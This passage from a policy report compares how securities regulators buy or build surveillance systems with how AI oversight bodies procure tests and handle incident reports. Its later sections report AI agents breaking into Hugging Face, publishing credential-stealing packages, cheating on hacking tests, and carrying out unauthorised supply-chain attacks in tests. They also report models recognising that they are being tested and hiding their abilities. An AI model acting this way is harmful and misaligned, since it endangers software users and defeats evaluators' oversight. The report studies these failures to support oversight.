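The SEC bought the system from Tradeworx, a firm that ran a hedge fund and a high-frequency trading business, which used computers to trade in fractions of a second. Tradeworx had already built software to record and process the feeds for its own trading. WatersTechnology's *Regulators Take Aim at Market Malfeasance with Industry-Supplied Surveillance System* says the purchase "turned heads" because the SEC had chosen a supplier under its own jurisdiction.

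A trading firm that hosts a regulator's system could learn which shares and dates investigators are interested in. SEC lawyers might also hesitate to bring a case against the company that keeps their system running. A subtler worry is that officials were using a tool designed by high-frequency traders to form their view of high-frequency trading, which the firm's founder, Manoj Narang, was publicly defending at the time.

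In the SEC's defence, the exchanges sold the same feeds to anyone who would pay, so Tradeworx gained no secret information about its competitors' orders. Nobody has shown that Tradeworx misused its position. Few people outside trading firms knew how to process a billion records a day, so the SEC might have waited a long time for a supplier with no ties to the industry.

The more lasting problem was the SEC's dependence on Tradeworx, which became clear when the contract came up for renewal. In *Intent to Sole Source MIDAS* (2017), a public notice to other suppliers, the SEC announced that it would negotiate only with Tradeworx. It called MIDAS "operations-critical" and wanted time-stamped records going back to 2008, which only Tradeworx could supply. Any competitor had one week to prove that it held historical data "identical" to Tradeworx's.

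Tradeworx had been recording the market feeds before MIDAS existed, and the SEC had let the contractor host the system. A competitor with better software still could not have caught up, because it could not go back and record the market of 2008. If the SEC had insisted from the start on its own complete copy of the archive, in a format that another company could use, it could probably have held a real competition in 2017.

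The SEC got a new supplier two years later, but only because the old one sold the business. By then Thesys Technologies, which had grown out of Tradeworx, held the contract. In November 2019 a market-data company called MayStreet bought the Thesys unit that ran MIDAS, and the SEC transferred the contract to it. MayStreet (2019) planned to install its own technology for capturing the data but to keep most of the system, including the storage, processing and access software, in the short to middle term. In 2022 the London Stock Exchange Group bought MayStreet, which made the SEC's supplier part of a company that runs exchanges.

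None of these sales seems to have harmed MIDAS. But the SEC picked a supplier once, in 2012, and has since worked with whichever company acquired the business.

### Who owns and runs CAT

Unlike MIDAS, CAT can trace an order from the broker that first received it to its execution or cancellation, and it gives each customer a code so that investigators can follow the same person across several brokers. The SEC ordered the SROs to build CAT, and they own it in equal shares through a company called CAT LLC.

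The SROs hired Thesys in January 2017 to build and run CAT, so the same small group of companies would have supplied both of the SEC's main systems for monitoring the market. The exchanges were supposed to start reporting that November but started a year late, with parts of the system unfinished. In early 2019 the SROs dropped Thesys and gave the job to FINRA, which had lost the original competition. Although FINRA already ran the older audit trail for shares, the SROs did not declare CAT complete until July 2024, twelve years after the SEC first required it.

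A FINRA subsidiary, FINRA CAT, now runs the system as a vendor to the SROs. FINRA is therefore one of CAT's owners, the parent of the company that runs it and one of its heaviest users, while the SEC supervises FINRA itself. FINRA is also unhappy as an owner. CAT's governing committee gives each SRO one vote, and four groups of affiliated exchanges held 21 of the 28 votes in June 2026, according to FINRA (2026). Important decisions need 19 votes, so two of those groups can block a decision together. FINRA has only one vote, although it oversees off-exchange trading, which makes up more than 40% of share trading.

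The SEC has no vote either, but it has a good deal of power over CAT. It wrote the rule on what CAT must collect, and it has to approve changes to the SROs' plan. The SEC made many of the important decisions about CAT while others paid for it, unlike the usual case of dependence on a vendor, where the customer pays and the vendor decides.

### Why CAT cost more than four times the estimate

In 2016 the SEC estimated that the Consolidated Audit Trail would cost about $55.8 million a year to run. The self-regulatory organizations' original 2025 budget for it was more than $248 million.

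The main reason is the growth in trading data. The plan was based on 58 billion records a day, or about 14.6 trillion a year. CAT took in 154 trillion events in 2024, according to figures the SEC cites. If the two counts are comparable, CAT was handling over ten times as much data as planned at less than half the expected cost per record, but the total bill was still about four and a half times what the SEC had expected.

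FINRA attributes much of the complexity and cost to the SEC's design choices. The rule and the plan specify how precisely to time each event, how quickly to link the records, and how long to keep them. Each requirement would help some investigators, and the SEC had little reason to consider whether a slightly slower or smaller system would be enough, because the savings would have gone to someone else.

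When the SEC looked for savings, it found large ones. In March 2026 it approved changes that let the SROs delete data more than three years old, process records more slowly and drop several kinds of report, and that cap their spending, according to regalert.today's *SEC Approves Amendment to NMS Plan to Further Reduce Costs* (2026). Together with relief granted the previous September, these changes could save up to $94.1 million a year, or 38% of the 2025 budget. The SROs had already cut the 2026 budget to about $156 million in December, and by March it was about $147 million.

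Some of this was probably waste, but deleting old records can make enforcement harder. The SEC generally has five years to seek a civil penalty, so it may now discover a fraud in time to seek one but after the orders have been deleted from CAT. In the MIDAS contract, the SEC had considered nine-year-old data valuable enough to rule out every other supplier.

### The dispute over who pays

At first the SROs lent CAT LLC the money. In 2023 the SEC approved a funding model that split the cost of each trade equally between the buyer's broker, the seller's broker and the relevant SRO. CFO Brew's *SEC approves new funding proposal for the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2023) reported a complaint from the Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association (SIFMA), which represents brokers, investment banks and asset managers, that brokers would bear over 80% of the cost. The formula assigns brokers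 two-thirds, and SIFMA's figure is probably higher because the SROs can pass their share on to brokers.

Another brokers' group, the American Securities Association, sued the SEC, and in July 2025 a federal appeals court struck down the funding model. The SEC's *Order Approving an Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2026) recounts that the court found the agency had failed to justify letting the SROs pass their third on to brokers, and had left CAT's actual costs out of its economic analysis. The judges did not object to the three-way split itself. Leaving out the actual costs is odd for an agency with over 100 economists, but easier to understand if the SEC did not have to pay those costs itself.

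CAT LLC stopped billing in November 2025. Its *2026 Financial and Operating Budget* (2025) assumed no revenue, in which case the company's $119 million reserve would run out around the end of September 2026. The company warned the SEC not to assume that any SRO would lend it more, and said there was "significant uncertainty" about whether CAT could continue.

A dispute about fees brought the most complete record of American trading within months of running out of money. The SEC had the legal right to use the data, but it would have been able to do little with them if nobody had paid to store and process them.

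In March 2026 the SEC approved a similar funding model that bars the SROs from charging members a separate fee to recover their third of the costs. The model expires at the end of March 2028, and the brokers have challenged it in court. FINRA points out that CAT still has no permanent funding, eleven years after the SROs first proposed a way to pay for it.

### Should the SEC own CAT?

In April 2026 the SEC opened a review of nearly everything about CAT, including whether to abolish it. Katten's *The CAT's Ninth Life* (2026), a law firm's summary, calls it unusual that the SEC asked whether it should own and operate the system itself.

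Most of the large players said that the SEC should at least pay for CAT. SIFMA's *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT* argues that brokers pay for a system they have no say in, while the SEC benefits most from it and "has no incentive to control what it costs." If the SEC had to ask Congress for the money each year, it would have to decide which features were worth having. FINRA makes much the same argument from the SROs' side, and adds that the SEC could require reports directly from brokers and exchanges, which no single SRO has the authority to do.

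In 1981 the industry objected to MOSS, and the exchanges took over the work. Forty-five years later, the industry wants the government to take it back. Brokers have an interest in no longer paying the fees, and some might not mind if Congress then gave the SEC too little money to watch them closely. But their point about incentives is sound, and the record of CAT's costs supports it.

The SEC agreed, and on 20 November 2026 it proposed to scrap the rule that makes the SROs run CAT. Exchanges and brokers would instead report to the SEC "or its designee", and Congress would provide the money. Randall (2026), in *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*, reports that the plan would remove more than $100 million in annual costs. That is close to the difference between the 2025 budget and the one in force by March, so most of it may be savings that the SEC has already made.

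Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, also supports the takeover but wants the money secured first. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog urges SEC to secure funding before taking control of trade-tracking system* (2026) reports the group's warning and the SEC's acknowledgement that CAT might have to compete with other programmes for money if Congress provides too little. Fees on trading would reimburse the government, so taxpayers need not bear the cost, but Congress would still have to approve the spending each year. At $147 million, CAT would use roughly 7% of an SEC budget of about $2.1 billion, and the SEC has cut back on computer systems before when money was short.

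Ownership would settle some of the four questions in the SEC's favour. The SEC would control the data and could replace the operator without persuading a committee of exchanges. But the new rule would let it appoint somebody else to run the system, and SIFMA has suggested FINRA CAT, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). FINRA CAT would be the sensible choice for a smooth transition, since brokers have already connected their systems to it. However, an arm of an organisation that the SEC supervises would then run the SEC's most important tool.

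The SEC would then need engineers who could tell whether FINRA CAT's bills and technical excuses were reasonable. If it takes over CAT without replacing some of the staff it lost in 2025, it will own the system without knowing how it works. The public can comment until 25 January 2027.

### Tools that regulators wrote themselves

The SEC has had fewer such problems with ARTEMIS, a tool its own staff built. It searches trading histories for people who may have repeatedly traded on inside information, such as a lawyer who buys shares in companies that their law firm's clients are about to take over.

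Insider-trading investigations traditionally started with one company. When its share price jumped on news of a takeover, officials asked who had bought shares beforehand. Most of those buyers are innocent, and one well-timed purchase proves very little. ARTEMIS lets staff start with the trader instead. They search a database of more than six billion trades, combined from the records of many past inquiries, for people who repeatedly buy shortly before good news. They can also look for accounts that make the same trades at about the same time, which may point to a shared source of information.

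A rough calculation shows why the history matters. Suppose one active trader in 50 happens to buy a company's shares in the fortnight before its takeover. By chance alone, only one in 6.25 million would do so before each of four takeovers. In practice, the purchases aren't fully independent, because some traders specialise in guessing which companies will be bought, so a person still has to review the results.

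David Engstrom, Daniel Ho, Catherine Sharkey and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar describe ARTEMIS in *Government by Algorithm* (2020), a study of how American federal agencies use AI. They found 157 uses or planned uses across 64 agencies. The agencies' own staff had developed 84, or 53%. Commercial contractors supplied about a third, and the rest came from universities, competitions and other partnerships. Engstrom and colleagues argue that tools built in-house are better suited to an agency's work and more likely to comply with the law, because the developers can talk to the users every day.

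The 53% is encouraging, but it counts a small experiment the same as a system that a whole agency relies on, and Engstrom and colleagues rated only a small minority of the tools as technically sophisticated. It also predates modern language models, which few agencies could build themselves. The figure shows that government employees can write useful software for their own work, but not that they could have built CAT.

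ARTEMIS is not entirely independent of the industry either. Its trading records come from the electronic blue sheets, which SEC staff access through a system that FINRA owns, operates and licenses to the agency. Staff depend on that system more than they used to because CAT no longer holds customers' names. An investigator who finds a suspicious pattern in CAT has to use blue sheets or a separate request to learn who was behind it. This dependence is fairly safe, since brokers must by law send the SEC the records and FINRA cannot excuse them from doing so. But blue sheets list only completed trades, so a tool built on them can find insider traders but will miss a spoofer's cancelled orders.

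Software written in-house also has a weakness that a vendor's product may not. An agency can read its own code only while it employs someone who understands it. If a program's author takes a buyout, the remaining staff might understand it no better than they understand software from Tradeworx.

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has taken the in-house approach further than the SEC. Firms must report their transactions to the FCA by the end of the next working day, and trading venues supply data on orders. The FCA's own staff write the algorithms that search these records, so they can change what they look for without asking a supplier. They also take outside advice, and in 2024 the FCA ran an event for companies and academics to try out new ways of detecting market abuse with AI.

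The FCA does rent computing power, though, and has moved much of its technology to Amazon's cloud. Under a 2023 law, it may also help oversee cloud companies that the Treasury designates as critical to British finance. The FCA could therefore supervise its own supplier, as the SEC did with Tradeworx. The risk seems smaller than it was with Tradeworx, because many companies rent out computers and a regulator that owns its data and code can move them to another provider, at some expense.

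The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, chose to buy a surveillance system rather than build one. In August 2025 it announced that it would replace its 1990s system with a platform from Nasdaq, which runs a stock exchange and also sells surveillance software to exchanges, brokers and regulators around the world. The CFTC has about a seventh as many staff as the SEC had before the recent cuts, so building a comparable system would have been a lot to ask of its staff.

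This looks like a safer purchase than MIDAS was. Many other customers have used the product and complained about its faults, competitors sell similar ones, and the CFTC can adjust the alerts without rewriting the program. But Nasdaq still owns the code, and some of the exchanges the CFTC oversees may be using the same software. If so, an exchange and the CFTC could both miss the same kind of manipulation. The CFTC would benefit from having a few analysts who search the raw data in ways Nasdaq did not think of.

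### Who supplies the tests for AI models

AI oversight bodies have started buying too, and they mostly need tests. In October 2026 Scale AI, an American company that produces training data and tests for AI models, published a chemistry benchmark called DualChem, the first from its research agreement with CAISSI. Its 600 questions have answers that could be used for good or harm, such as how to carry out a chemical process that works equally well for making a medicine or a poison. Scale tested about 30 frontier models on it. They answered about half the questions correctly on average, and the best about 67%, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might be dangerous.

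The government chose the subject, and Scale wrote the test with experts it could assemble faster than a small agency could. Max Fenkell, who runs Scale's government relations, said the company could do the same "over and over again" in other fields, which is an attractive offer for a centre with $15 million a year.

The questions are the most valuable part of DualChem. Scale keeps them secret so that developers cannot train models on them, which makes it important who holds copies. If CAISSI has the full set and may use it without Scale, it can test a new model and check the marking itself. If it has to ask Scale to run the test, it is in the same position as the SEC was with Tradeworx in 2017, and that position will get worse each year as Scale's record of past scores grows. A new supplier could write 600 more questions but could not easily find out how a 2026 model would have answered them,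 because the model might have been withdrawn by then.

Scale also has close ties to the AI industry. In 2025 Meta, which builds frontier models, paid more than $14 billion for a non-voting 49% stake in the company and hired its founder. Scale has earned much of its money by selling training data to AI developers, so it could end up helping to train the same models it writes government tests for. There is no sign that these ties affected DualChem, and it is hard to bias a chemistry question in one company's favour. A more realistic problem is that the questions could leak, which CAISSI could guard against by adding some that Scale has never seen.

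Fenkell rightly said the government "has to be the one to make the analysis", which is harder than buying the test. An official can't tell from a score of 67% whether the model would help a novice make a nerve agent or merely pass an exam, so CAISSI still needs its own chemists.

In 2025 the European Commission also invited bids for about €9 million of technical help in assessing the risks of general-purpose models. It divided the work into six lots, including ones for chemical and biological weapons, cyber offence, loss of control, and software to test AI agents. Splitting the work should make it easier to replace a contractor who does badly. But the AI Office's safety unit, which has about 40 people, then has to manage several outside teams that use different methods, and someone in the unit has to understand each method well enough to defend the results against a developer's lawyers.

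The EU has dealt with conflicts of interest more directly than the SEC did in 2012. The AI Act allows the Commission to appoint outside experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, but they must be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, so an AI equivalent of Tradeworx could not do the job. Few organisations can evaluate models well, and some of the best known, such as METR and Apollo Research, already work inside AI companies. They take care to protect their independence, but the Commission will have to decide how strictly to interpret the requirement, and a very strict interpretation might leave it with nobody good enough to appoint.

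Inspect, the testing software that UK AISI released in May 2024, avoids most of these problems. The user supplies the test, which consists of a set of problems, a procedure for getting the model to attempt them, and a method of marking the answers. The procedure may include giving the model tools such as a web browser. Inspect runs the model through the problems and logs each step, so that other people can see why the model failed. Switching to a different company's model usually takes a small change to the settings.

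Anyone can read, copy and change Inspect's code for free. If UK AISI lost its budget, the AI Office could keep using Inspect, and if the institute's engineers left, outside programmers who know the software could replace them. The institute can publish the software while keeping dangerous test questions secret. Researchers elsewhere also find faults and contribute tests, which gives a public body some of the benefit of a larger staff.

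Because Inspect is open software, developers can study how it presents tasks. If published logs end up in training data, a model might learn to recognise the format and behave better when it sees it. Testers can disguise the format, but they have to remember to do so. Inspect's users also need access to a model to test it, so they can test an unreleased model only if its developer agrees to share it.

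Public bodies could use Inspect to keep control of the tests they buy. A contract could require the supplier to deliver each test in a form that runs on open software, with the questions, the marking method and the full logs of earlier runs. Officials could then rerun a sample themselves and hand the rest to another contractor if they were unhappy with the first. The SEC would have been in a much better position in 2017 if its first MIDAS contract had included such a clause.

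## Can staff cope with false alarms, and what do they miss?

A regulator that controls its own surveillance software still needs people to review what it flags. Most of the flags will be wrong even if the software is very good, because only a tiny share of trading breaks the law.

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a market has 1,000,000 trading episodes a day (an episode is one trader's activity in one share) and 50 of them are abusive. A detector catches 90% of the abusive episodes, which gives 45 true alerts. It also wrongly flags 0.1% of the other 999,950, which gives about 1,000 false alerts. Analysts therefore receive about 1,045 alerts a day, and the detector's precision, the share of alerts that concern a real violation, is about 4%.

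If each analyst can review ten alerts a day, the regulator needs about 105 analysts for this one detector. Each analyst works through false alarms for more than two working days for every violation they find.

Catching more of the offenders would hardly help, because even if the detector found all 50, about 95% of its alerts would still be false. To reach a precision of 50%, the regulator would have to cut false alerts from about 1,000 to 45, or about one in every 22,000 innocent episodes.

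A regulator can easily cut false alerts by flagging only the most extreme behaviour, but it would also lose some of the 45 true alerts. A low false-alarm rate is therefore little evidence that a system works well unless you also know how many offences it misses.

### How NASD reduced its alerts

In 1997 NASD, the brokers' association that policed the Nasdaq market, began using the Advanced Detection System to search trades and quotes for patterns of rule-breaking by brokerage firms. *The NASD Regulation Advanced-Detection System (ADS)* (Kirkland, Senator and colleagues, 1999) reports that the system processed about 2 million transactions a day and had generated over 10,000 alerts. By 2007, NASD's successor FINRA was handling more than 400 million trades, quotes and orders a day, according to *Research Challenges and Needed Resources for Data Mining in Financial Market Regulation* (Goldberg,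 2007). FINRA covered more markets by then, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. But a detector with a fixed error rate produces more false alarms as the data grow, so a regulator has to keep improving its software to keep its staff's workload steady.

The best-documented system is SONAR, which NASD introduced in December 2001 to look for insider trading and fraud. Goldberg, Kirkland and colleagues describe it in *The NASD Securities Observation, News Analysis & Regulation System (SONAR)*. Because insiders trade ahead of news, SONAR started by processing wire stories, usually 8,500 to 10,000 a day and sometimes as many as 18,000, along with about 1,000 company filings. It looked especially for five kinds of announcement, including mergers and earnings, that accounted for more than 85% of past insider-trading cases. It then checked whether each story was new, because news services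 often repeat old stories and nobody can trade ahead of news that is already out.

Next, SONAR measured how the share's price and trading volume moved before and after the announcement, and how much an insider could have gained or avoided losing. A statistical formula combined these measurements with the evidence from the news into a score between 0 and 1. SONAR modelled 25,000 securities this way and sent analysts 50 to 60 alerts a day.

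NASD compared four months of SONAR with four months of SWAT, the system it replaced, which dated from 1988:

| | SWAT | SONAR |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 10,247 | 4,829 |
| Alerts that analysts chose for fuller review | 59 | 180 |
| Share of alerts chosen | 0.58% | 3.73% |
| Time to check one alert | 30–60 minutes | 15–20 minutes |

SONAR produced half as many alerts but three times as many that seemed worth pursuing. Part of this improvement was due to a sharp fall in the stock market during SONAR's four months, which Goldberg and colleagues think probably led to more fraud and more insiders selling to avoid losses. Even so, analysts dropped more than 96% of the alerts after a first look, which is very close to the figure in the worked example.

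These figures count reviews, and a review may find nothing wrong. A press release from AAAI, the artificial intelligence association that gave SONAR an award, describes 180 cases that NASD had referred to the SEC or the Justice Department. The paper reports the same number of reviews, so the release probably mislabels reviews as referrals. Neither document reports how many alerts led to a penalty.

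The false alarms were still manageable. Each took 15 to 20 minutes to check, so two or three people could handle a day's alerts, and the insider-trading and fraud teams had about 30 people between them. NASD moved the equivalent of nine full-time jobs from checking alerts to the later stages of review.

Those later stages are harder to speed up. Goldberg's 2007 presentation includes an alert about a broker that bought a bond at $70.40 and sold it to a customer at $73.40 in the same minute, a mark-up of more than 4%. The broker said the bond hardly traded, but FINRA's staff checked the audit trail and found that 34 other firms had made 260 trades in it the previous week, and that this broker's mark-up was by far the highest. Software can easily calculate a mark-up, but a person had to think of checking the broker's claim. Goldberg listed time and brainpower as FINRA's most critical needs.

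NASD also adjusted SONAR's thresholds to produce as many alerts as its analysts could evaluate. This is sensible, but it means the number of alerts reflects the size of the staff more than the amount of crime.

### How to read an accuracy figure

Every week, a team of analysts reviewed a selection of SONAR's alerts and near-alerts, marked each as wanted or unwanted, and used the results to retune the formulas. In one review, SONAR classified 94% of 201 examples correctly. That figure can't be compared directly with the 3.73%, because the analysts had judged 89 of the 201 examples to be worth an alert, and suspicious trading is far less common in the market.

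SONAR wrongly flagged 7 of the 112 unwanted examples, or about 6%. At that rate across all 25,000 securities, analysts would have received more than 1,500 false alerts a day. Its real error rate must have been much lower, because the unwanted examples were near-alerts, which are the hardest cases to classify. A regulator buying software should therefore ask how common the offence was in the vendor's test data before considering the accuracy.

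Nasdaq's surveillance platform, which the American futures regulator has chosen, is a current example. The only performance figures here come from the vendor. Nasdaq (2024) reported that analysts who tried a new generative-AI feature, which gathers company filings and news about a suspicious trade, estimated that it cut investigation time by 33%. In the worked example, that would reduce the number of analysts needed from 105 to about 70. The estimate rests on the analysts' impressions during a trial, and the feature would not make the alerts more accurate.

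A year later Nasdaq (2025) announced "80% pump-and-dump detection accuracy" from a pilot with Saudi Arabia's market regulator. In a pump-and-dump scheme, promoters talk up a share and then sell their own holdings at the inflated price. The software found 80% of the schemes in a historical sample. It could have found all of them by flagging every share, but Nasdaq gives no false-alarm rate, so another regulator cannot work out how many analysts it would need. The sample also presumably contained only schemes that had already been identified, so the software may still miss the ones that have always escaped notice.

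### Estimating offences that nobody caught

Researchers can't count undetected offences, but they can sometimes estimate them, as long as detection works better in some circumstances than in others. Comerton-Forde and Putniņš (2014), in *Stock Price Manipulation*, give an example. Imagine 100 people, half with high IQs and half with low ones, and ten manipulators in each half. Investigators catch nine of the low-IQ manipulators but only one of the high-IQ ones. Anyone who counted prosecutions would conclude there were ten manipulators, when there are 20.

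Suppose researchers can also see who likes taking risks, and each half contains ten such people. In the low-IQ half, where detection works well, nine of the ten risk-takers turned out to be manipulators. If the same is true in the high-IQ half, it also contains nine manipulators, eight of whom were not caught. The estimated total rises to 18, close to the truth.

The method needs a factor that affects whether people offend but not whether they get caught, or the other way round. Comerton-Forde and Putniņš mostly rely on timing. If a share closes unusually high and falls back the next morning, the reversal may attract a regulator's attention, but it comes too late to influence the manipulator's decision. They argue that even if manipulators can see the reversal coming, they act on what they expect, while the regulator sees what actually happened. The results are similar when they change how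 the model treats abnormal returns.

Their study covers the manipulation of closing prices in the United States and Canada. A fund manager might buy heavily in the last minutes of a quarter, for example, to make the fund's holdings look more valuable in its report. The researchers found 184 prosecuted instances, each involving one share on one day, and compared them with about 1.25 million other closing prices. They estimate that about 1.1% of closing prices were manipulated, and that there were between 308 and 326 unprosecuted instances for every prosecuted one.

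Surveillance software may have caught some of those. Regulators told the researchers that they often detect manipulation but cannot prosecute it, because an innocent trader may have good reasons to buy just before the close. Proving intent usually takes something like a recorded phone call or an email. Sometimes the regulator only warns the trader. The study cannot separate cases that regulators detected but did not prosecute from cases nobody noticed.

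It does suggest that the misses are far from random. Manipulators seem to choose moments when their trades will look normal. On the 1% of share-days when manipulation was most likely, surveillance had an estimated 0.06% chance of catching it directly, compared with 4.5% on other days.

The ratio of more than 300 to one is based on only 184 instances, all from eight legal cases, so the exact number deserves little trust. But even if it were 100 times too high, prosecutions would make up only about a quarter of the total.

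Patel and Putniņš (2021), in *How much insider trading happens in stock markets?*, applied the same method to 453 prosecuted American cases from 1996 to 2016. They estimate that insider trading preceded one in five mergers and one in 20 quarterly earnings announcements, and that the authorities detected and prosecuted about 15% of it. They also note that John Shad, the SEC chairman who ended MOSS, said in 1986 that fraud accounted for a fraction of 1% of securities transactions, while the prosecutor Preet Bharara later called insider trading "rampant". Both could be right, because even if insider trading precedes many mergers, the illegal trades before each one may be a handful among thousands of legal ones.

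The authorities' record looks much better on insider trading than on manipulation of closing prices, partly because of how the studies count cases. Comerton-Forde and Putniņš count each manipulated share on each day as a separate case. If a fund manager manipulated 50 closing prices and prosecutors could prove only five instances, the other 45 would count as misses. Insider trading is also easier to look for, because investigators can use a merger announcement to work out which share to examine and roughly which dates.

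Both studies give some reason to think that spending helps. Comerton-Forde and Putniņš estimate that a 1% increase in a government regulator's budget per listed share reduces closing-price manipulation by 2% and raises the prosecution rate by 1.5%. These estimates depend mainly on how budgets changed over time in two countries, so other changes in those years could explain part of them. Patel and Putniņš find that the chance of detecting insider trading before earnings announcements rose over two decades to as much as 30% in 2016. The SEC's resources grew over that period, but in 2010 it also started paying whistleblowers, so some of the improvement probably came from tips.

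If 1.1% of closing prices are manipulated, the offence is also far too common for the worked example to apply. Out of a million episodes, 11,000 would be abusive, and about 91% of the same detector's alerts would be correct. No real detector does nearly that well, because manipulated closing prices look so much like ordinary ones. For the same reason, some of the alerts analysts dismiss as false are probably real offences that nobody could prove.

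### Incident reports from AI developers

AI regulators have no audit trail to search, so they rely partly on developers to report incidents. The number of reports depends on what the law counts as an incident, and the definitions so far seem much more likely to produce too few reports than too many.

LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains the problem in Europe. Developers of the riskiest models must report "serious incidents" to the AI Office without undue delay. But the Act's definition of a serious incident was written for finished AI products, before legislators added the rules on models. The definition covers deaths and serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, only harm to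 property could plausibly have applied, and "property" seems to mean physical objects.

The European Commission's guidelines, which do not bind companies or courts, also count serious cybersecurity breaches. Of three known incidents in three months, the AI Office definitely received a report of one. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face break-in to the office, according to LawAI. It did not report an incident in May in which its agents flooded a public library of Ruby software with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' passwords and other credentials. It has not said whether it reported a breach of an Australian government health portal in June.

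California's law, SB 53, sets an even higher threshold for reporting. A developer has to report the theft of a model's weights, or a loss of control over a model, only if somebody dies or is injured, so a foreign government could steal a leading model's weights without triggering a report. To be reportable under the catastrophic risk category, harm must involve at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. A developer must also report a model that deceives it to get around controls, but only if the deception shows "materially increased catastrophic risk", which is hard to judge.

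Even when the law applies, the developer's account of events can be “short and plain”, according to LawAI, though the developer must also say when the incident happened, why the law covers it and whether the model was in internal use. The public gets an annual summary, so outsiders can't follow the number of reports during the year. California's governor has asked officials to recommend a broader definition that would cover incidents like the Hugging Face break-in.

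LawAI wants California to require reports of specific events, such as a cyberattack by a model or the theft of unreleased weights, whether or not they cause harm. That would be a clear improvement, because a developer can tell whether such an event has happened without estimating the risk of a catastrophe. LawAI would also require reports of near misses and anything else the developer thinks important for public safety.

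Reports of near misses could be a source of false alarms. In July 2026, UK AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its tests of hacking ability. If every time a model broke a test's rules counted as a near miss, developers could be filing reports constantly. American banks, which face penalties for failing to report suspicious payments, already file millions of reports a year, far more than investigators can follow up. LawAI's reliance on the developer's opinion would limit the number of reports, but it would also let the developer choose the threshold, whereas NASD chose SONAR's thresholds itself.

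### Tests that exaggerate the danger

A test of an AI model can also raise a false alarm. If a model is supposed to break into a computer but finds the answer in the test files, it gets credit for a skill it has not shown. An official who looked only at the score would overestimate the model's hacking ability, although the cheating might be worrying for other reasons.

Tests of behaviour are harder to interpret. In September 2026 UK AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. (A supply-chain attack plants malicious code in software that other people rely on.) A developer could fairly object that the model may have known it was in a simulation and treated the attack as part of a game.

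UK AISI has reason not to dismiss alarming simulation results. In July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project during one of the institute's own tests. The institute later replayed the scenario to find out why, and telling the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test did not make it attack less often. Some alarming results may still be false alarms, but a developer that claims this should have to show that its model behaves better when it believes the target is real.

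Staff also need time to read what the model did. The record of an agent's work on a long task can run to millions of words, so UK AISI has released a tool called Transect. It helps testers follow the work and decide which parts to examine closely. AI testers now do some of the same work as SONAR's analysts, who relied on software to pick out the few items worth a person's attention.

### Tests that miss it

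The more common error may be to test a model with too little computation. Testers usually limit how many tokens, the chunks of text a language model reads and writes, a model can use on each problem. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, compare this to testing a human expert under severe time pressure. A model that runs out of tokens before solving a problem gets the same score as one that cannot solve it.

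McFadyen and colleagues at UK AISI and two universities ran up to 12 models on seven sets of problems. On the five sets outside cybersecurity, they allowed 5 million to 30 million tokens per attempt, ten to 1,000 times the usual limits. They let the models submit several answers and summarised earlier work when it grew too long for the model to handle. On several sets, including the hacking tasks, the models did substantially better with more tokens. Newer models usually gained the most, so a test with a fixed limit could understate the abilities of each new generation by more than the last.

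In July 2026 the institute warned policymakers about this in *More compute, more capability*. Models solved about 8% of its hacking tasks only when they could use more than 10 million tokens, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*. One simulated attack on a computer network would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. The institute had based earlier estimates of progress on a limit of 2.5 million tokens. At that limit, every model would have failed the simulated attack, and an official could have concluded that none was capable of it.

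The token limit also changes how fast AI seems to be improving. The best models could handle hacking tasks that take a person about two hours with 2.5 million tokens, and about 14 hours with 50 million. The length of task that models could complete doubled every 67 to 91 days at the lower limit and every 40 to 50 days at the higher one. A government that used tests at the lower limit to decide when to prepare for a threat would start too late.

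More tokens do not help with every task. On a set of medical questions, models stopped improving within the usual token limit. The Decoder reports that extra computation helps most when a model can check its own work, such as by running a program to see whether it breaks in. Models in the hacking tests were told when they had succeeded. This is fairly realistic because real attackers usually know too. Somebody trying to make a toxin with a model's help gets much slower feedback, so tests with low token limits may be less misleading for that risk.

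A cheap test also remains useful for judging what a poorly funded criminal could do. But a foreign intelligence service can pay for more tokens, and the price of using a model keeps falling, so an attack that only a government can afford this year may soon be within a criminal gang's budget.

MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) quotes UK AISI's conclusion that “the most informative evaluations may be expensive.” McFadyen and colleagues used data from 71 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each and up to 50 million tokens per attempt. A model that failed every attempt would use nearly 18 billion tokens. UK AISI can afford that, but it is a serious expense for a smaller body, and hacking is only one of the dangers to test for. The institute has since released software that stops a test once the result is precise enough.

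More computing power will not help if the model recognises the test and holds back. In April 2026 UK AISI put an open-source AI agent called OpenClaw in a sealed-off test environment and tried to hide where it was running. The agent still identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. This does not show that an agent would behave differently once it knew who was testing it.

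The replays of the July incident are more worrying in this respect. Newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5, but they also said more often that they were being tested. Anthropic may have trained them to behave better, or they may have become better at noticing tests, and we can't tell which from the attack rate alone. METR raised a related doubt about whether Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Manipulators who trade when surveillance is weakest create the same difficulty for market regulators, who mostly see the offences their systems are good at catching.

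Nobody can yet estimate what AI tests miss as Patel and Putniņš did for insider trading, because there are too few known cases to learn from. But AI testers can create cases on purpose. In an auditing game, one team prepares some models that hide their abilities, and another team tries to identify them. Because the organisers know which models are hiding something, they can count the misses directly. UK AISI has used such a game to compare ten ways of detecting hidden abilities. However, a model that learned to hide its abilities by itself might do so differently.

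### Which mistake costs more

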